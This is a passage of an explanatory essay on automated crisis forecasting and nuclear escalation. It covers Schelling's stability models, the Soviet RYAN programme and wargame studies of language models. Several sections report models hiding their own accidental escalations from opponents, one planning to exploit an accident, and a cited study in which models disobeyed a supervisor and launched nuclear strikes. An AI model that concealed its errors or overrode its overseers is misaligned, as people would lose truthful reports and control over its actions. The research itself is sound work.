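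Soviet commanders placed air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The officers in charge of the exercise had evidence of this and did nothing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board credits them with minimising the risk, but adds that they relied on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed. Software programmed to match an opponent's alert level would have raised NATO's, giving Soviet observers another sign of a coming attack.

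Some historians consider the episode the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others think this view is greatly exaggerated. US intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, but the Board found in 1990 that the evidence had never supported such a categorical judgement. Soviet documents released since then support a position between the two. According to the National Security Archive (2018), they confirm that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees".

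### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, shows how it might fail even when neither side wants to fight. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot out of fear that the other is about to, or that the other expects to be shot at.

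Suppose that in a crisis, striking first costs a side 20 and suffering a first strike costs 100. If the opponent will strike with probability p, waiting costs 100p on average, so striking looks better once p exceeds 0.2. (Unlike in the earlier threshold rule, the side that strikes pays the 20 even if its forecast was right, because it has still started a war.)

Suppose each side puts the chance that the other will attack at 15%, and one of them disperses its aircraft as a precaution. The other notices, raises its estimate to 18% and disperses its own. The first side sees that and raises its estimate to 21%, which gives it a reason to strike that neither side had at the start.

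Schelling found that fears would not build up in this way between two perfectly rational sides that knew all the relevant probabilities. Suppose each side knows that the other has a 10% chance of attacking through accident or madness, so that waiting carries an expected loss of 10 and striking an expected loss of 20. Both wait, and each can see that the other has the same reason to wait. If side A's chance of an irrational attack rises to 25%, side B has a reason to strike first, and side A foresees this and attacks too. Either war is certain, or the risk of war is no greater than the original risk of an accident.

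Fears can build up gradually if people react from nervousness, or if both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that feels more threatened will set its system to respond on less evidence. The system will then miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, any of which could lead that side to attack by mistake. The side is now more dangerous to its opponent, which adjusts its own system in the same way. Schelling calls such a warning system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". A predict-act system would fit that description if its commander lowered the confidence threshold whenever the opponent seemed more dangerous.

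The outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's chance of attacking because of a false alarm is 2% plus a fraction, s, of the other side's chance. Both will then settle at

2% / (1 − s).

They settle at 4% if s is 0.5, 10% if it is 0.8, and 20% if it is 0.9. At 20%, a deliberate first strike starts to look as good as waiting. If s is 1 or more, they never settle. When the two sides react differently, Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of their values of s is less than 1. A nervous side with a value of 1.5 can therefore be stable opposite a calm one with a value of 0.5.

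Forecasting software adds another reason to hurry, even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose a country needs five days to disperse its missiles so that they could survive an attack. If the opponent's software would take six days to detect the dispersal, the country can disperse them safely. If better software detects it on day two, this ordinary precaution becomes dangerous, because the opponent could strike while most of the missiles are still in their usual places. The country's leaders must then either leave the missiles exposed or consider using them first.

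### Project RYAN

The Soviet Union tried systematically to forecast an American surprise attack. From 1981 the KGB's main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov. Staff ordered above all not to miss an attack will tend to tolerate false alarms.

The resulting programme, RYAN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), combined reports from intelligence officers with a computer model. The KGB created 300 posts for it. Its catalogue eventually contained 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. East Germany's intelligence service, the Stasi, thought it could monitor 226 of them to some degree. If each of those had an independent 1% chance of appearing for a harmless reason in any month, at least one would appear in about 90% of months.

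The computer model scored the Soviet Union's strength against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. It combined about 40,000 weighted items, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, but by 1984 its score had fallen to 45. If it had reached 40, the KGB and military leaders would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

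Such a score may indicate something about whether an American attack would succeed, but very little about whether American leaders intended one. A partly redacted passage in the Board's review refers to a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board also found that the model was apparently separate from military operational plans, and saw no evidence of contingency plans based on it. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

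Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, called the reporting a "vicious circle". Officers abroad had to send in alarming information even if they did not believe it, and their reports alarmed headquarters in Moscow, which then demanded more. In March 1984, headquarters praised the London office's report about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

Nate Jones, a historian who co-wrote *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than earlier accounts did. The catalogue included, for example, the aircraft from which a US president would run a nuclear war. Some officials involved also saw the danger. In August 1984, a senior KGB officer told the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, that they must not be deceived by faulty indicators, and Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis.

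The fear faded when the attack did not come and some of the leaders who had most expected it died or lost their posts. In January 1985, a KGB officer from London tried to discuss the programme with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive". Such scepticism had time to develop because people had to decide whether to act on the forecast. A system set to respond automatically at a score of 40 would have done so regardless of their doubts.

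### How quickly an exchange can grow

A simple model shows how two automatic systems could escalate together. Suppose the size of each side's response is a fixed multiple of the other's last move. If the multiple is 0.8, the responses shrink to about a tenth of the size of the first move after ten exchanges. If it is 1.2, they grow to about six times its size. At five seconds per exchange, ten exchanges take 50 seconds. A three-minute human review would end after 36 exchanges, when the responses would be about 700 times the size of the first move.

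The disturbance grows if each exchange multiplies it by more than one, regardless of how quickly the exchanges happen. With a multiple of 1.2 and one exchange a day, it grows about sixfold in ten days, but leaders would have those ten days to notice the pattern and order a smaller response.

The model omits most of what would limit a real exchange. Forces run out of missiles, ships take hours to move, and a government facing a much larger response may back down. Jammers, radars and attacks on computer networks could plausibly react to one another every few seconds, but armies could not. The model also omits some dangers. It assumes each side sees the other's moves perfectly, whereas a real system might mistake a small move for a large one. Its multiple of 1.2 also doesn't capture the move from jamming to firing, which is a different kind of action.

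In a wargame that RAND, a US research organisation, reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because the same setting may also determine when a weapon fires. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If an opponent turned back six of its twelve aircraft, a person might see an offer to de-escalate, while software that assessed each aircraft separately might report six remaining attackers.

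This was one exploratory game, so it can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. People made the strategic choices, unlike in wargames with AI players, such as the one described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026).

White's main analogy is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. White attributes the crash to competing high-frequency trading algorithms that reacted to each other faster than any person could intervene. Each algorithm may have followed rules that seemed sensible to its owner, but together they produced a result that hardly anyone wanted.

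The market soon recovered. During the crash, an automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped to halt the fall, and exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Neither remedy is available in a military crisis. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, so none of them is in danger from rivals during a halt. Rival states have no common authority that could make both of them pause, and a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards. A state that pauses alone may lose its ships to a rival that has not paused.

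The analogy may exaggerate the danger in another respect, because trading programs can make many thousands of trades in a second, whereas a missile battery may have only a few dozen missiles. But traders learn from constant contact with each other's programs, and two armed forces may have no such experience until their systems interact in a crisis.

### How automation could steady a crisis

Automatic defences can make a first strike less attractive to both sides. In the earlier example, a side lost 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck, so striking became worthwhile when the probability of being attacked reached 20%. If a reliable defence reduced the loss from being struck to 40, that threshold would rise to 50%. If the opponent's defences also raised the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold would rise to 75%. Each side could then be much more suspicious of the other without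 having a reason to attack.

Soviet fears in the early 1980s had a basis in this kind of weakness. Most Soviet missile submarines were in port, and the bombers might have needed days to get ready. The Board estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. A country in that position has good reason to act on a doubtful warning. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Automatic defences around missile silos and air bases serve that purpose.

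A missile shield for a whole country can give an opponent more reason to fear a first strike. Suppose each side has 100 missiles and one side's shield can stop 20. The shield would be of little use against all 100. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 80 of the opponent's missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 20, and the opponent can work this out too.

Better warning may also reduce panic. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and give leaders more time to consider a response. Schelling suggested that a rich country might pay to improve its opponent's warning system, since the opponent's false alarms put both countries at risk.

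Schelling also warned that some improvements could be destabilising. Leaders may use a better system to catch more attacks rather than to reduce false alarms. Suppose an old system catches 90% of attacks, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each year. A new system lets leaders choose between catching 90% with a 1% chance of a false alarm and catching 99% with a 4% chance. Nervous leaders may choose the second setting, which would make false alarms twice as likely as before.

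The most controversial claim is that automated threats could deter an opponent because the side making them can no longer back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A government that hands a nuclear decision to a machine might gain the same advantage.

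Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Participants first read an ambiguous warning and then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version, humans kept control of the launch, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the forbidden action. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

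| Participants | Did they think nuclear use was more likely? | Were they less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| **800 members of the UK public, 2023** | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, up from 11% |
| **About 1,060 members of the UK public, 2024** | Yes | No significant difference |
| **117 UK members of Parliament, 2024** | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

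The second study used milder wording and omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The MPs' results are the most relevant to policy. They are also the hardest to explain, because automation made the MPs less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Making the threat explicit lowered the MPs' average willingness to defy it by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat lowered the average by only another 0.18.

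Participants were answering a hypothetical question, and they had read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real opponent might suspect a bluff. The threat also helped an invader, so it would not necessarily make the world more stable even if it worked. If both sides made such threats, neither could back down, and a false radar track might be enough to start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, and they worry that the possible advantage will tempt states to build them.

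### Circuit breakers, restrained defaults and hotlines

White wants military networks to have "circuit-breakers". Without a common authority, each state would have to build its own, but a breaker on one side can still help. Suppose that, in the model with a multiple of 1.2, one side's software must stop after two automatic responses and wait for a person. The opponent's software would then have nothing further to answer, and the exchange would end at 2 to 2.5 times its original size.

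That works only if the opponent is reacting rather than carrying out a planned attack. An enemy who knew about the breaker could trip it with two feints before the real attack. The breaker should therefore stop automatic actions against the opponent's forces and territory, but not automatic interception of incoming weapons. It should also count actions across the whole force. If 20 ships each had a separate limit of two, they could take 40 automatic actions before every breaker had tripped.

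Restrained defaults could prevent an exchange from growing. If the opponent answers each move with one 1.2 times as large, a disturbance will fade as long as one's own multiple is below about 0.83. One side's restraint can therefore be enough, though at a multiple of 0.8 the disturbance shrinks by only 4% with each pair of moves. White's "silent standby", which an opponent does not see, would work better. Able Archer is the best historical support for a restrained default, although the officers who did nothing could not have known that it would turn out well.

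Silence can also look threatening. If a fleet that normally sends a lot of radio traffic suddenly goes quiet, an opponent may suspect a surprise attack, as American analysts might have done when Japan's carriers went silent in 1941. A force on silent standby should therefore keep sending its normal signals.

Rivals would find it difficult to agree on restrained settings for automated responses. Schelling points out that one side cannot observe how much evidence the other requires before it responds, and that if someone breaks the agreement, the result may be a war, after which no penalty would matter. Visible measures, such as keeping strike aircraft far from a border, are easier to check. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) describes such cooperation with a potential enemy as a way for a country to improve its own military position, not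 give it up.

Hotlines are most useful when one side has made a mistake and the other can check the explanation. A government could say that a missile had launched by accident and would fall in the sea, and the opponent's radars could confirm its path. A promise not to attack is harder to believe, since a government planning a surprise attack would make the same promise. Still, Schelling argues that if both sides prefer peace and understand the risks, talking alone could produce an informal agreement that neither would want to break.

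The best time to set up a hotline is before a crisis. During the RYAN period, KGB headquarters read about NATO plans to improve crisis communications and called them a "significant sign of preparations for a sudden nuclear missile attack". A line that both governments build and test together is less likely to cause such a misunderstanding. Leaders still could not use it during a 50-second exchange. They would first need circuit breakers to stop the automatic responses, and the authority to keep those responses off while they talked.

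## How language models forecast and escalate in simulated crises

A hotline can keep an accident from escalating only if the side that made the mistake admits it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises and, at random moments, replaced a model's move with a more violent one. The model was told that the change was an accident, and its prompt invited it to consider telling the opponent, but no model ever told the opponent.

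These games are useful for judging predictive command and control systems because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own, much as those systems would.

### Payne's tournament

Payne used three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side led a technologically advanced state with more nuclear warheads, and the other led a state with a larger army.

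Every turn had three phases. The model first reflected on the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then forecast the opponent's next action and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

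The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a number: 0 for returning to the starting line, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. The models received only descriptions of the actions, without the numbers. The side that chose the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game. These rules reward escalation, so an aggressive move may only reflect a strategy for winning the game.

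### Good forecasts on average, bad ones at the end

| Model | Forecasts | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| **GPT-5.2** | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The bias is the opponent's actual move minus the forecast move. GPT-5.2 tended to forecast too much restraint, which would lead an automatic system to miss attacks. Gemini tended to forecast too little, which would cause false alarms.

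Accuracy to within 50 points is a loose standard for conventional actions, which are close together on the scale. A forecast of border incursions, which score 50, counts as accurate whether the opponent lodges a diplomatic protest (3) or bombs targets deep inside the country (90). Some opponents were also easier to predict than others. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts came from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne's figures include no simple baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

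An average can also hide the one error that decides a game. If ten forecasts miss by 30 points and the eleventh misses by 600, the average error is 82, slightly lower than Claude's average. Claude missed by 600 points on turn 11 of a 12-turn game it was close to winning. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won. Claude had noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but its forecast did not reflect this. Gemini made a similar mistake before one of its defeats.

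Behaviour in calm periods was a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis. Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time when they were below 200 points, but went beyond its signals 70% of the time between 200 and 500 points. Software that had learned from Claude's early moves to predict its actions from its signals would have underestimated those actions as the crisis escalated.

Payne does not report how often the high-confidence forecasts were right, so readers cannot tell from the games whether the models' confidence was calibrated. A commander could not use these results to set a confidence threshold.

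### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew, but in half of those games one side won outright well before the deadline.

| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 33% | 187 | 198 |
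| **GPT-5.2** | 0% | 75% | 78 | 200 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 25% | 38% | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 points or more in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which it could cross when defeat was certain.

The scoring could explain this more simply. On the last turn, a side that is behind will lose anyway, and its opponent has no later turn in which to retaliate, so it has almost nothing to lose by launching a nuclear strike. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

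Whatever the cause, anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it restrained. Software that responds to an incoming attack always works to a deadline, so buyers should test it with deadlines.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Once a model took any nuclear-level action, even a verbal warning, it had a 5–15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the scale. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The opponent saw the action but could not see that it was unintended.

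In the reasoning that Payne quotes, models attribute their opponents' accidental escalations to character. After Claude escalated by accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances.

The opponents' guess was reasonable, though. Payne's figures imply that the models went at least 50 points beyond their own signals about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, more than half were deliberate. The side that knew the truth failed worse by staying silent. Gemini even planned to exploit one of its own accidents, because the opponent now believed Gemini was more willing to take risks than it was.

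Three games reached all-out nuclear war (1,000), and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) in one and a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725) in the other, and accidents raised both to 1,000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's accidents could only make things worse and that each model's totals include them. The totals do overstate how far GPT-5.2 was willing to go, but its choices were still dangerous, because a single accident could turn a final warning into all-out nuclear war.

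The post also criticises press coverage of the study. A release from King's College London, Payne's university, reported that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while the paper reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The paper's count includes every action from 450 up, some of which are threats, so actual use may have been less common. According to the post, Payne's chart shows that even the most aggressive model took such actions in at most 11% of its moves.

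A model that rarely makes a nuclear move on any given turn can still be likely to make one during a long game. If each move independently has a 1% chance of being nuclear, the chance of at least one in 100 moves is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This cumulative chance should matter more than the chance per move to an armed force that plans to run such software for months.

The models rarely de-escalated. None ever chose any of the scale's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. After a move of 450 or more, the opponent de-escalated only 14% or 18% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two counts is used.

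### Five answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole games, but on a much larger scale. For their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 responses.

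In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up 8% of ERNIE's responses, the lowest share of any model, and 23% of GLM's, the highest. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear force in more than 1.9% of its responses, and Claude never recommended it.

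The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five runs of each prompt differed only in the order of the options. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, and this share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

This is a serious problem for a system that acts on one run. Suppose a model would recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a particular prompt. A system that receives that recommendation can't tell from the answer that most other runs would have produced a different one. Running the model several times and taking the majority makes the output more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. With five runs, a majority vote cuts the chance of recommending the threat from 20% to about 6%. But if the model would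 recommend the threat in 60% of runs, the vote raises the chance to about 68%.

The riskiest design would rerun the model as reports arrive and act on the first recommendation to respond. If each run independently has a 20% chance of recommending a response, and the model runs once a minute, the chance that the system acts within ten minutes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even if nothing in the crisis has changed.

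Consistency does not make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Changing which country was deciding had a larger effect than adding pressure. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of responses when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was, in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may be appropriate because nuclear doctrines differ, but a forecast based on such answers could change with the opponent's name alone.

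### One model under three sets of rules

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, and it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of the benchmark's escalation responses. In a third study, it launched nuclear weapons every time researchers prompted it in English.

The third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), gave nine models the final decision in a ten-round game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory. The opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each model 30 times with its side losing, level or already winning.

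Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of runs when it was losing, 93% when the sides were level and 40% when it was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and in none when it was level or winning. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whether they were losing, level or winning.

The language a model reasoned in also affected its launch rate. When Sonnet was in the winning position, telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to use Japanese gave 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but cannot inspect the models' training data to check. An officer configuring a planning aid would have little reason to expect that a language instruction could change its advice on nuclear war.

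Together, the three studies suggest that calling a model "escalatory" or "restrained" means little without specifying the rules, the options and the prompt.

### Reducing escalation and civilian harm

Rivera and colleagues studied this question before any of these models existed. They had five language models play eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback.

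Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* to see whether ordinary users could reduce escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
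| Ask the model to balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. If an option has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has an 80% chance of choosing a word that leads to a restrained action and a 20% chance of choosing one that leads to a violent action. At a temperature of 0.5, those probabilities become 94% and 6%. Lowering the temperature makes the violent action less likely only when it is already the less likely choice. If it started at 60%, the same change would raise it to 69%.

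Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that, especially as it still escalated in every version. The score also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave up everything would score well. Instructions may also fail with other models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. The changes are still worth making because they take almost no effort, but a commander should not rely on them.

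Drinkall adapted the same wargame, with six nations instead of eight, to test whether models obey the laws of war. The models' attacks became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a hospital or a railway station. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

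Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged violence, since half of the 30 options were strikes, including five on civilian targets. Six nations each choosing three actions at random per turn for 14 turns would average 42 attacks on civilian targets per simulation. The models averaged far fewer, between 0.9 and 3.5, but did not avoid civilian targets reliably enough for software that recommends real strikes.

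### Comparisons with people

Payne, Drinkall and Jensen's group did not put human players through the same tests, so it is hard to say whether people would have done better. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed with the scenario. Payne adds that those models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a more basic failing in a forecaster. The models in Payne's own games gave different, often accurate descriptions of their opponents, but those opponents were other language models.

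Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models produce evidence about language models, not human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. If so, a model might overestimate how readily a real government would carry out a threat. But GPT-5.2 erred in the opposite direction in Payne's games, so a model's errors could go either way. Panda and Reddie would use the models to write scenarios and help human players think through an adversary's likely responses.

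All these studies used general-purpose models that read and wrote text. The models commanded no real forces and received no sensor data. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Touchent tested some newer models than Payne did, but stronger models have since appeared.

Testers could adapt Payne's method for those tests because it records each forecast before the opponent's move is known. They would need to use human opponents, ask for numerical probabilities instead of three levels of confidence, and run each forecast several times. They could then measure calibration.
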